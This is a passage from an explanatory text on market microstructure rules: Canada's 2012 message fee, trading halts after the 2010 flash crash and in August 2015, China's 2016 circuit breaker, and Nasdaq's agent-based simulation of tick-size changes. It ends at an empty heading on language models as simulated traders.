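The actual price in April was about 0.022 cents per message and 5.5 cents per trade. Under the old system, a typical 200-share trade cost about 2.2 cents. The average message-intensive trader in the study sent 250,000 messages and made 5,000 trades a day, or 50 messages per trade. The table shows the cost of one 200-share trade in cents.

| Messages per trade | Old fee | New trade fee | New message fee | New total |
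|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 50 (average) | 2.2 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 250 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 22.0 | 27.5 |

The average fast trader's cost per trade tripled, but three quarters of the increase came from the charge on trades. The total was also small compared with the rebate of about 62 cents that the exchange paid when someone accepted a 200-share limit order.

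Cutting messages by 30 percent, from 50 to 35 per trade, would have saved this trader $16.50 a day. That saving is a poor reason to accept more risk, because in the example above it would disappear if q rose from 20 percent to 20.04 percent.

### Fewer messages and wider spreads

Traders cut their messages after Canada introduced the fee. Malinova and colleagues had Toronto Stock Exchange data on 248 companies for March and April 2012, with an identifier for each trader. They used February's data to class 94 of 3,516 identifiers as message-intensive, meaning those in the top 5 percent for both total messages and messages per trade.

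Total messages fell from 20.0 million to 14.6 million a day. The percentages in the study imply that the 94 message-intensive traders sent 31 percent fewer messages and everyone else sent about 4 percent fewer, so nearly all of the drop came from those 94 traders.

Malinova and colleagues think that uncertainty about the price explains much of this reaction. IIROC had published the formula, but nobody could calculate the price without predicting how many messages everyone else would send. The first bills arrived in early May, after the period covered by the study's data. Flanagan (2012), in *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate*, reported from a conference that month that fast traders were paying less than some people had expected. But a Getco executive said that the size of the message charges had surprised some firms.

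If traders had cut back on messages because they feared a much larger bill, their messages should have partly recovered once they saw the real one. Korajczyk and Murphy compared the three months before the change with the three months after and found that fast traders' orders fell by 21 percent. This smaller drop fits a partial recovery, but it could also reflect their use of different stocks and a different definition of a fast trader. Monthly message counts for the same traders would show whether messages recovered.

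The average quoted spread rose by about 9 percent in April. To test the later steps in the chain, the study compared three quantities, in *basis points* (hundredths of a percent of the share price):

| Measure | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Half-spread that traders actually paid | +0.35 |
| Price movement against the limit order in the next five minutes | +0.82 |
| What was left for the owner of the limit order | −0.44 |

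The second row is what we would expect if orders were out of date more often. Spreads widened by less than half as much, so traders who posted limit orders ended up worse off. The fast traders may have lost less, because they often sell what they bought well before five minutes have passed.

For a 200-share trade at the sample's average price of $24.20, the wider half-spread cost the trader who accepted the offer about 17 cents more, while the average market maker's fees rose by only 4.4 cents. This comparison is rough because the study's average gives rarely traded stocks as much weight as heavily traded ones. But it suggests that market makers widened the spread by more than the increase in their fees. The extra risk from updating their offers less often could account for the difference.

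This depended on the fee applying to all the market makers at once. If only one had paid it and widened its spread, investors would have traded with its rivals at the old prices.

### Was it the fee?

The study has the same weakness as the German fuel studies, because the rule took effect for every trader on the same day. The researchers adjusted for permanent differences between stocks and for a daily index of expected volatility in the American market. They also estimated how much spreads widened for each drop in messages, but this estimate relies on the same comparison of March with April. It also assumes that the fee affected spreads only through messages, although the charge for each trade rose too.

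Trading was also much quieter in April. The average value of shares traded fell by 24 percent, almost as much as the number of messages did, and spreads are often wider when trading is thin. But a quiet month should also have reduced other traders' messages, which barely changed. Malinova and colleagues add that a chart of American message traffic shows no notable drop in April. The fee probably caused most of the fall in messages, but the slow month may have caused some of the increase in spreads.

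The effect on spreads seems to have lasted. Korajczyk and Murphy found similar changes in trading costs when they extended their data to June 2013.

### Who gained and who lost

The study followed 125 identifiers that handled orders for *retail* traders (members of the public) and 109 classed as institutions because they built up very large positions. The estimates are in basis points, and those marked with an asterisk could be due to chance.

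| Change in April | Retail | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spread paid on market orders | +0.15* | +0.49 |
| Price movement against limit orders | +0.94 | +1.14 |
| Same-day return, market orders | −1.85* | +5.20 |
| Same-day return, limit orders | −5.85* | −1.83* |
| Same-day return, all orders | −3.93 | +1.36* |

The same-day return compares the prices a group traded at with the closing price. For retail traders, it fell overall by about $3.93 per $10,000 traded. Most of the drop seems to have come from their limit orders, which made up 46 percent of their trading. The researchers had predicted that slow traders' limit orders would be no riskier than before. One possible explanation for the drop is that fast market makers were at the best price less often, which left more retail orders there when a well-informed buyer or seller arrived.

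Institutions paid wider spreads but made better returns on their market orders, and they shifted toward using them. If institutions know more than other traders, this shift may in turn have increased losses for everyone posting limit orders, even if those orders were as up to date as before.

A later version of the study, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, changed the result for retail spreads. It reports that retail investors paid 9 percent more and that the market-wide spread rose by 13 percent. Korajczyk and Murphy, citing a 2018 version, put the retail increase at 0.9 basis points, six times the 2013 estimate. Every version reports that spreads widened, but the versions differ on whether ordinary investors paid more on their market orders.

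### Cheaper trades for the biggest investors

Korajczyk and Murphy studied 1.2 million institutional trades worth at least $100,000 each. Institutions usually split such trades into many small orders to avoid notice. A fast market maker that detects the pattern can cancel its offers and post worse ones, or start buying the same stock. The fee made these reactions more expensive.

They split the cost of a trade into a fixed part and a part that grows with its size. After April the fixed part rose by 3.0 basis points, while the part that depends on size fell by 14.5 percent. These estimates imply the following changes:

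| Size of trade | Change in cost |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | +$30 |
| $720,000 (average) | +$77 |
| $2.1 million | None |
| $6.8 million (top 1 percent) | −$770 |

Trades above the break-even size of $2.1 million were only 7 percent of all trades but made up about 45 percent of the money traded. The part of the cost that grows with trade size fell most, by about 28 percent, for institutions whose earlier trades had been the most profitable. In *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (2020), Korajczyk and Murphy conclude that the fee increased the subsidy that informed traders receive from uninformed ones.

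This subsidy isn't necessarily bad, because investors have less reason to research a company if market makers quickly take away the profit from what they learn. Prices will then contain less information. Korajczyk and Murphy cite research by Brian Weller that links algorithmic trading to this problem.

### The case for charging

The simplest argument for a message fee is that someone has to pay for the computers that process the messages. The 94 message-intensive traders sent 82 percent of messages but did less than a fifth of the trading by value, so charging by shares traded would make others pay for processing their messages. Jones (2013), in *What do we know about high frequency trading*, accepts that fees are appropriate if excessive messages impose costs on others, but warns that a message tax may act like a tax on trading and reduce share prices.

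Another argument concerns races for speed. When news makes an order outdated, its owner tries to cancel it while other programs try to trade against it. The winner may be ahead by a tiny fraction of a second, a lead that is worth a lot to that firm but does little for investors. All the firms have to keep buying faster equipment to avoid falling behind. IIROC's fee was badly suited to this problem because it charged the same for fast and slow messages. Twenty programs sending one message each would have paid less than half a cent in total.

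Some countries charge traders specifically for fast order changes. Italy introduced such a charge in 2013. According to the Tax Policy Center, an American research group, France's charge applies to automated traders that send, change or cancel orders within half a second. A trader that changes or cancels more than 80 percent of its orders in a day pays 0.01 percent of the value of the changed or cancelled orders above that limit.

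Suppose a program sends 10,000 orders worth 5,000 each in the local currency and quickly cancels 9,700 of them. In France, 1,700 of the cancellations would exceed the limit and cost €850. At Canada's April 2012 rate, all 20,000 messages (the orders, cancellations and 300 trades) would cost $4.40. A French market maker would need an exemption or a very different strategy. It could avoid the charge by waiting half a second before canceling, but Canadian programs often reacted within 5 milliseconds. Waiting 100 times as long would leave it far more exposed to trading at outdated prices.

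The effect of a fee may also depend on market conditions. Korajczyk and Murphy describe a theoretical model in which a fee like Canada's narrows spreads when prices are calm and widens them when prices are volatile. A monthly average could hide both effects.

### The fee since 2012

IIROC merged with another regulator in 2023 to form CIRO, whose *Fee Model* still includes the message fee. Under CIRO's 2024 proposal, monthly invoices would show the cost per message, so firms could at least use last month's price as a guide.

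A newer fee change could provide better evidence than the 2012 one. The 2012 rules gave special treatment to registered market makers, and Mondaq's *CIRO's Proposed Integrated Fee Model* reported that CIRO planned to eliminate a discount for qualified market makers. The new fees took effect on 1 April 2025, according to CIRO's *Integrated Fee Model* (2025). The 2012 studies lacked a comparison group, but here researchers could compare stocks in which those firms did much of the market making with stocks in which they did little.

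## Trading halts after the 2010 flash crash, and their failure in August 2015

Market makers protect themselves from outdated prices by canceling their offers, as Canada's trading programs did thousands of times a day. If most of them cancel at once, a moderate order can move the price a long way. This happened in the United States on 6 May 2010, in the flash crash. American exchanges responded with a rule that stops trading in any share whose price moves too far too fast. On 24 August 2015, the rule stopped trading more than a thousand times, often while prices were recovering. Both events involved conventional trading programs and people, not LLM agents.

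### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate American futures and share trading. It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, at any price. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

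Fast trading programs were among the first buyers. They rarely hold large positions, so after accumulating about 3,300 contracts they began to sell too. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too. By 2:45 few other buyers remained, and the fast programs were largely trading with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

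All this trading counted as volume, so it made the fund company's program sell faster. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in the next minute, as others resell it. The program then sells 0.09k more contracts in that minute, so β for this cascade is 0.09k. At k = 5, β is 0.45 and the extra selling fades. If k is above about 11, β exceeds 1 and sales grow every minute. The true k is hard to measure because most of the day's trading had other causes. The program had a fixed total to sell, so this feedback could speed up its sales but not increase the total.

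The E-mini fell more than 5 percent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at its exchange, CME, paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the program kept selling until 2:51.

Many individual shares were still falling. Firms' systems had automatically stopped trading when prices moved too fast, and some orders reached placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, as low as one cent and as high as $100,000. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down 1,010 points, or about 9 percent, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010).

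### The dispute over causes

The joint report does not name the seller, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that other outlets had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company replied that about 250 firms had been trading E-minis during the fall, and that the price had risen during its own selling. The claim about the price is weak, since the price also fell steeply during that selling. The point about other firms has more support, because between 2:32 and 2:45 the seller's program sold about 35,000 contracts, while the traders regulators called fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 overall.

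In a survey cited in *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on an early version of the main academic study, more than 80 percent of American retail financial advisers chiefly blamed computer systems and high-frequency trading. The final version of the study, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), used records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. When prices collapsed, the most active high-frequency traders traded as they had before, keeping their holdings small and selling when they had bought too much.

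This does not entirely clear the fast traders, because the same habit becomes harmful when nobody else is ready to buy. An earlier version of the study concluded that they had made the price swings worse without triggering the crash.

In 2015 American authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the 2010 crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called *spoofing*. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. He had used similar orders on many other days without causing a crash, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

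Rule-setters got a more practical lesson from the five-second pause than from the search for a culprit. The pause seems to have given buyers time to return, but it happened only once, so the price may have been about to recover anyway.

### A moving band around each price

The SEC approved a first set of trading halts for individual shares in June 2010, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. Trading stopped for five minutes if a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Because completed trades triggered the halts, one mistaken trade could stop trading in a large company's shares. Moise (2023) lists this problem along with too many halts in large stocks and poor auctions for restarting trading.

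In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing these halts with a system called *limit up–limit down*, which blocks trades at extreme prices before they happen. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the current version with a share in a large company:

1. The average price over the past five minutes, here $25, becomes the reference price.
2. Nobody may trade more than 5 percent away from it, which means below $23.75 or above $26.25.
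3. If the lowest price at which anyone will sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Buyers can still accept those offers, and sellers can cancel them. If either happens for all of them, normal trading continues.
4. Otherwise, trading stops on every exchange for at least five minutes. The exchange that lists the share then holds an auction to restart it.

The auction price becomes the new reference price. If the share reopens at $22, the new band runs from $20.90 to $23.10. Most smaller companies have a 10 percent band, and very cheap shares have wider ones.

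The band follows the price, so it protects against sudden gaps but lets investors gradually mark a company down without triggering a halt. During a steady decline, a five-minute average is about two and a half minutes behind the current price. The reference price also updates only when the average has moved by at least 1 percent. A share with a 5 percent band can therefore fall by roughly 1.6 percent a minute without reaching the edge. At 1 percent a minute, it would lose 45 percent of its value in an hour without triggering a halt.

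In 2025, 11 percent of the 97,195 countdowns led to halts, or about 43 halts a day across the whole market.

### Funds without a reliable price

On Monday 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after steep falls in Asia. In a research note on that morning, SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 *exchange-traded products*. Most such products are funds that hold a basket of shares or bonds and trade like a share. The 327 products averaged more than three halts each, while 80 percent of all exchange-traded products had none.

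A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because market makers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this they must know what the basket is worth and be able to trade its contents, and that morning they often could do neither. The opening pages of the staff note, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, report that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. Halts then interrupted trading in some of the shares that had opened.

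A market maker in this position can offer a very low price to cover its risk, or stop making offers. The number of fund shares on offer near the market price was more than 90 percent below normal in the opening minutes, while trading in funds of most sizes rose to at least five times its usual level. Investors who had left orders to sell at any price sold at very low prices.

The halts probably didn't start this withdrawal. SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared 926 funds. The quarter of funds with the largest drop in offers were five times as likely to halt as the quarter with the smallest. The economists measured that drop in the first minute of trading, when few halts could have happened yet, so most of it must have had another cause. The quarter of funds with the largest jump in trading were seven times as likely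 to halt as the quarter with the smallest, but this result is harder to interpret because trading was measured over the whole first hour, and halts affect how much people trade.

The funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to halt as those that moved with it least. Gerig and Murphy suggest that investors in a hurry to get out of American shares sold these funds first. They also show that, in a group of 20 similar funds, four characteristics perfectly separate those that halted from those that didn't, but this is weak evidence with so many characteristics and so few funds.

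Late openings at the NYSE can't be the full explanation either. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, points out that a Nasdaq 100 fund with no NYSE-listed shares fell just as far below the value of its holdings as a large S&P 500 fund did.

Halts seem to have kept market makers away for longer. WisdomTree's *ETFs reflecting on August 24 one year on* compares the company's fund of Japanese shares, which traded in an orderly way, with funds of American shares. The Tokyo market was closed, but traders could work from its closing prices. For some American funds, repeated halts in the underlying shares left traders with no agreed price. The comparison is useful, although WisdomTree sells such funds and had reason to blame the halts.

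A separate safeguard was designed to halt trading across the whole market if the S&P 500 fell 7 percent. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8 percent, but the published index fell only 5.2 percent, so the safeguard never operated. The index was still using Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened on the NYSE.

### Halts on the way back up

Trading in one fund of low-volatility S&P 500 shares stopped 35 seconds after the market opened. It resumed at 9:36 and stopped again 15 seconds later, the shortest time the rule allows. The same thing happened at 9:42 and 9:48. Trading resumed again at 9:54 and lasted 32 seconds. In the first half hour, investors could trade this fund for less than two minutes.

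The rule's design helps explain these repeated halts. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $25 a share, but a flood of sell orders makes the fund reopen at $18. With a 5 percent band, nobody may pay more than $18.90. Buyers bid $18.90, no informed owner will sell at that price, and 15 seconds later trading stops again. If each auction reopens the fund at the edge of the old band, it takes seven halts and more than half an hour to get back to $25.

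Auctions could move the price further than this, but some exchanges capped the move. Nadig reports that 60 percent of the day's halts came while prices were rising from their lows. In these cases, a rule meant to prevent mistaken prices often kept them in place, and the delay left other traders without a price to rely on.

The timing of the bands made matters worse. In 2015 they were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading, then narrowed at 9:45, just as many funds were recovering. A wide band would have cut the seven halts in the example to four.

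The wide bands also did not trigger halts during some of the sharpest early falls. Shares in six of the 41 largest companies dropped more than 20 percent below Friday's close soon after opening, and only one of the six had a trading halt.

### Repairing the reopening

The exchanges first changed how the reference price was set at the opening. When a share opened without a trade, the reference price had been the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. If a rarely traded fund closed at $25 and its first offers the next morning were $10 to buy and $30 to sell, the reference price was $20. The 20 percent opening band for such funds then capped trades at $24, so an investor willing to pay the previous day's closing price could set off a halt. Since July 2016, the reference price in such cases has been the previous close. The number of halts then dropped significantly, according to the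 SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

The second repair dealt with repeated halts. The fund industry association ICI had complained that exchanges had no common procedure for restarting trading. Other exchanges could resume trading a share if the listing exchange had not reopened it after ten minutes. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) required them to wait for the listing exchange's auction, unless that exchange had a technical failure. From November 2017, if buyers and sellers could not agree within the auction's price range, the listing exchange extended the auction and widened the range. The fund in the example could then climb from $18 to $25 in one long halt instead of seven short ones.

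A third change removed the double-width bands at the open, and for most smaller companies at the close. The exchanges had replayed past trading under the narrower bands and found that countdowns and halts at the open could quadruple for ordinary shares and triple for funds. But they expected the actual increase to be smaller, because trading programs would be adjusted to keep their offers inside the new bands.

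The Lucas critique applies to the replay, which measured only what the new bands would have done to old orders. The exchanges had no estimate of how much trading behavior would change. The SEC accepted that measuring this in advance was impractical, approved the change, and asked for an analysis afterwards.

Unlucky timing complicated that analysis, because the change took effect on 24 February 2020, when the S&P 500 opened 2.4 percent lower on fears about COVID-19. Any comparison of the weeks before and after would mix the effect of the narrower bands with that of one of the most volatile periods in the market's history. If the exchanges had first introduced the bands for randomly chosen shares, they could have compared those shares with the rest during the same crisis.

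### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

The pandemic also tested the market-wide safeguard, which had last halted trading in 1997. Under the current version, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. The first two levels do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The times and closing prices here come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021).

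| Date | Trading stopped | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were the exchanges and advisers from large trading and investment firms, so they were partly judging a system that they ran or relied on. Nobody can observe how the market would have moved on those days without a halt, and on three of the four days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. Stronger evidence for the group's conclusion is that no halt led directly to a second one.

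The halts did reveal a problem in how the rules for futures and shares worked together. Before three of the four halts, E-mini prices had fallen by the overnight limit of 5 percent, so traders could not use them to judge how much further shares were likely to fall. CME later widened the limit to 7 percent and agreed to reopen futures five minutes before shares after a halt, so that the share auctions would have a futures price to work from.

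Halts in individual shares also rose sharply that month, as Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reported. But March 2020 was a different test from August 2015, because prices were falling mainly on real bad news, which no halt could reverse. In 2015 the danger was that funds would trade far from the value of their holdings.

### China's four-day experiment

China's market-wide halt rule took effect on 1 January 2016 and lasted four trading days. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7 percent move closed the market until the next day. Individual investors did about four fifths of the trading in China, so this case is mainly evidence about people.

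On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 percent in the early afternoon. After the 15-minute halt, the loss reached 7 percent within a few minutes, and the market closed. On 7 January, the market closed before 10 a.m., after less than 15 minutes of trading. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening.

The regulator denied that the rule was the main cause of the falls but accepted that it had a *magnet effect*, in which prices move faster toward a limit because traders fear being stuck behind it. Subrahmanyam (1994) had described the logic in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. For example, an investor might need to sell today to repay a loan. Selling at once means accepting a price 1 percent lower than waiting might bring, but if the market closes first, the investor expects to lose 4 percent by the time it reopens. Selling at once is then worthwhile if the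 chance of a closure is above one in four. Each sale pushes the index closer to the limit and raises that chance for everyone else, so investors who would have waited start to sell.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of investors who disagree about a share's prospects. The possibility of a halt lowers the price and increases volatility beforehand, which makes a halt more likely.

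The rapid falls after each reopening fit this theory, but two days are too few to establish it. Investors were also worried about a weak economy and a falling currency, and a ban on share sales by major shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. The Shanghai market kept falling after the rule was suspended and lost more than a fifth of its value over the month, so the rule was not the only reason for selling.

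China's limits were more likely to act as a magnet than the American ones. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points closed China's market for the day, while in the United States it took a further 6 points to trigger another halt, which lasted only 15 minutes. Shorter halts also give investors less reason to sell early. If being stuck for five minutes costs the investor in the example an expected 0.5 percent, that investor should never accept a price 1 percent lower to avoid it. The two countries also differed in who was trading, so the contrast does not show that programs resist the magnet effect better than people.

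### Do halts do more good than harm?

The best argument for price bands is that they prevent trades that exchanges would later have to cancel. Suppose a market maker buys a collapsing share at $5 and sells related futures to limit its risk. If the exchange then cancels the purchase, the market maker is left with only the futures position, which may lose a lot of money as prices recover. A market maker that expects its trades to stand has less reason to leave when prices fall. This would have a helpful second-order effect, since every firm that stays makes the market safer for the others.

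The evidence for the bands is favorable but limited. In its 2019 order, the SEC reported that exchanges canceled six or more trades in one share on fewer days under the bands than under the 2010 halts or before them. It also cited an analysis by its own economists that found less extreme short-lived volatility, although the result depended on the method. Both findings compare different years, so markets may have been calmer for other reasons. Another study found more halts and canceled trades in smaller securities under the bands than under the earlier halts. The SEC replied that the study's data predated the 2016 repair, so faulty reference prices could explain the result.

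Short halts in individual shares probably do more good than harm, at least on ordinary days. They last minutes and affect few investors, and a single mistaken trade can be very expensive. The case for halts is weaker when prices across the whole market move together, because each halt then removes information that traders need to price other securities. The changes made after 2015 should reduce this problem. The exchanges say the changes worked well during volatile trading in February 2018, but a disorderly opening with hundreds of mispriced funds would be a harder test.

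Closing the market for the rest of the day is much harder to defend when the limit is close enough that investors rush to sell before the market reaches it. The American limit, a 20 percent fall, is far enough away that this has not been a problem, and the market has never reached it under the current rules.

The next change will extend the bands, which currently apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., to overnight trading. The Operating Committee is preparing the overnight versions as exchanges move toward longer trading hours. An SEC document describes a plan in which the exchanges first collect data on overnight trading and then use it to propose protections. Night trading is usually thin, so a few unusual trades could set a misleading reference price, much as a bad reopening auction did in 2015. The data will also come from traders who face no overnight bands, and their behavior may change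 once the bands exist.

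## Forecasting a rule change with simulated agents

American exchanges replayed old orders under new trading bands, but a replay cannot show how traders will respond to the bands. Researchers can try to forecast that response with a simulation, because simulated agents can change their behavior when the rule changes. A model of the Nasdaq stock market is a useful test of this approach because its builders made forecasts before a real rule change and later compared them with what happened.

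### A simulated stock market

In the late 1990s, Nasdaq's *tick size*, the smallest step by which prices could move, was a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. Nasdaq was expected to cut it to one cent, a change called decimalization, and from about 1998 to 2001 a team at the company BiosGroup built an agent-based model to work out the effects. Darley and Outkin, two members of the team, described the work fully in their 2007 book *A NASDAQ Market Simulation*.

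The model has a single share, whose true value rises and falls at random. Investors see only a rough estimate of this value. Some buy when the price is below their estimate and sell when it is above, while others follow recent price trends. Market makers learn from the flow of investors' orders, so they generally know more than investors. The model also includes the exchange's procedures for handling orders.

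Some market makers followed fixed strategies, and others learned by trial and error, in some cases with the same Q-learning method as Calvano's pricing programs. When an agent went bankrupt, the simulation could replace it with one that used a new strategy. Learning let the team explore strategies that real traders had not yet discovered (Outkin 2012, *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*), which a forecast based only on past trading can't do.

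### How smaller steps could make prices worse

Smaller price steps, or ticks, should help investors, because market makers can compete by a cent at a time. But they also make it cheaper to jump ahead of somebody else's offer by beating the best available price by one tick. The team called traders who did this parasites. They add little to the market's capacity to absorb large orders.

Suppose a market maker offers to buy at $20.00. A parasite offers one tick more and buys from the next seller. If the price then rises, the parasite sells at $20.10. If it doesn't, the parasite sells to the market maker at $20.00 and loses only the tick. With equal odds and a tick of t cents, its expected profit per share is

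½ × (10 − t) − ½ × t = 5 − t cents.

The parasite loses an average of 1.25 cents a share at the old tick of 6.25 cents, but gains an average of 4 cents a share at a tick of one cent. The market maker misses the profitable purchases and ends up with the shares that the parasite no longer wants, so it has a reason to offer worse prices or buy fewer shares, which would be a second-order effect of the smaller tick.

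In the simulation, parasites interfered more with *price discovery* as the tick became smaller. Price discovery is the process by which a price comes to reflect what a share is worth. Outkin (2019), in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, measured the interference by how far the price was from the true value.

### Fitting the model to real traders

To calibrate the model, the team first adjusted it until simulated trade sizes, volumes and prices had roughly the same statistical pattern as real ones. It then used Nasdaq's audit records, which identified the market maker behind each trade, to reproduce how individual firms changed their prices. For some fairly simple strategies, the simulated market makers matched the real ones with a precision of 60 to 70 percent.

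The second step matters because many different sets of traders can produce the same overall price pattern. Two models that fit the past equally well may give different forecasts for a new tick size if their market makers behave differently. But even a perfect match would show only that the model captures how firms behaved under the old tick size.

The simulation also produced patterns that nobody had built into it. Very large price moves were more common than the random changes in true value could explain, although the agents had no instruction to follow the crowd. Spreads tended to bunch at a few sizes. In 1994 researchers suggested that similar bunching among real Nasdaq dealers was a sign of collusion. The simulated dealers did not collude, so bunching alone doesn't prove collusion, though the real dealers may still have colluded.

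### Five out of six

Nasdaq began the switch with a small group of shares on 12 March 2001 and extended it to the whole market over six weeks. The table compares the team's main predictions with the evidence Outkin later gave for them, much of it from a 2001 study by Nasdaq's economists.

| Prediction | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Worse price discovery | Strong but indirect support |
| Trading volume up by 15 to 600 percent | None given |
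| No clear effect on investors' wealth | Signs that some types of investors did not benefit |
| Sudden shifts in market makers' strategies | Unambiguous support |
| More bunching of spreads | Prices clustered at certain values |
| More effective parasites | More traders stepping ahead of customers' orders |

In 2019 Outkin counted five of the six predictions as correct. The incorrect one was probably the prediction about volume, the only one for which the earlier comparison found no supporting evidence.

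This record is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. Someone guessing at random on six yes-or-no questions would get at least five right 11 percent of the time, and the forecasters judged their own work. Several predictions were hard to get wrong. The predicted change in investors' wealth was not statistically significant even in the simulation, so almost any result would have fit it. The predicted range for volume ran from slightly more trading to seven times as much.

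A forecast should also be more accurate than a guess that the next change will have the same kind of effect as the last one. The team's data showed that market makers' strategies shifted suddenly when Nasdaq cut its tick from an eighth to a sixteenth of a dollar in 1997. Anyone who knew this could have predicted another shift without a simulation.

The prediction about price discovery is the most interesting and the hardest to check, because nobody can observe a real share's true value. The rise in stepping ahead supports the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that prices became less accurate. Outkin also points to the later growth of high-frequency trading, but faster computers and new electronic markets contributed to that growth along with decimalization.

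The model was most useful for identifying a plausible side effect and explaining how it would arise, but it gave Nasdaq little idea of how large that effect would be.

### Testing larger steps on real shares

The SEC took a different approach with its Tick Size Pilot, which ran from October 2016 to September 2018. Some members of Congress and others hoped that larger ticks would make it more profitable to trade and research small companies. The pilot raised the tick from one cent to five for the shares of about 1,200 smaller companies, chosen at random and divided into three groups, and kept the tick unchanged for a control group of similar size.

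One test group had to post prices in five-cent steps but could still trade at prices in between. The second also had to trade in five-cent steps, with some exceptions. The third followed the second group's rules, plus a limit on trading away from the exchanges that displayed the best prices. Comparing the groups helps separate the effects of the three rules, which would not be possible if the whole market had changed in the same way.

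On average, spreads widened in the test groups and traders offered more shares at the best prices, but the effect depends on how wide a share's spread would naturally be. If it would be 2 cents, a five-cent tick forces it up to 5, and an investor buying 200 shares pays about $3 more relative to the midpoint. The new tick changes little for a share whose spread would naturally be about 15 cents.

The pilot also offers some support for the main concern raised by the Nasdaq model. Lee and Watts (2021), in *Tick Size Tolls*, found that the test shares had less algorithmic trading and that their prices reflected more of the news in earnings reports before release. This fits the idea that larger ticks can improve price discovery, though the evidence covers only earnings news. The pilot also raised the tick for small companies, while decimalization cut it for all of Nasdaq, so reversing the sign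 of the pilot's results would not give a reliable estimate for 2001.

Even with a control group, firms could move business from one group to the other, as in the advertising auctions, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. The pilot also had a planned end, so firms had less reason to redesign their programs than they would under a permanent rule. Lucas made a similar point about temporary tax credits.

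### The half-penny tick that has not started

In September 2024 the SEC adopted a half-cent tick for shares that cost at least a dollar and have an average spread of 1.5 cents or less. According to Davis Polk's *Reg NMS resized*, the SEC estimated that the new tick would apply to almost 1,800 stocks and about 66 percent of all shares traded. Exchanges would recalculate the average spreads twice a year.

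The SEC had first proposed ticks as small as a tenth of a cent. Katten's *SEC revises tick size access fees and round lot definition* notes that commenters worried this would make stepping ahead easier, the problem the Nasdaq model had predicted. In the earlier example, cutting the tick from 1 cent to 0.1 cents raises the parasite's expected profit from 4 cents to 4.9. Most of the gain from smaller ticks came from the 2001 change, but traders who could not profit at one cent might be able to at a tenth of a cent.

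The rule still isn't in force. The SEC paused it in December 2024 during a court challenge. The challenge failed in October 2025, and the SEC then postponed the rule twice. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) moved the start to the first business day of November 2027, because firms were already preparing for longer trading hours and other changes. An industry group had warned that starting so many changes in one year could cause unexpected feedback between exchanges.

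The half-cent tick may change again before then. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reported in October that the SEC planned to revise both the tick size and its limit on exchange fees. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reported that proposals could come in early 2027.

If the rule takes effect as written, its cutoff will create a natural experiment. A share with an average spread of 1.4 cents would get the new tick and one with 1.6 cents would not, although the two might otherwise be very similar. Forecasters could publish predictions for both groups before November 2027.

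### Language models as simulated traders

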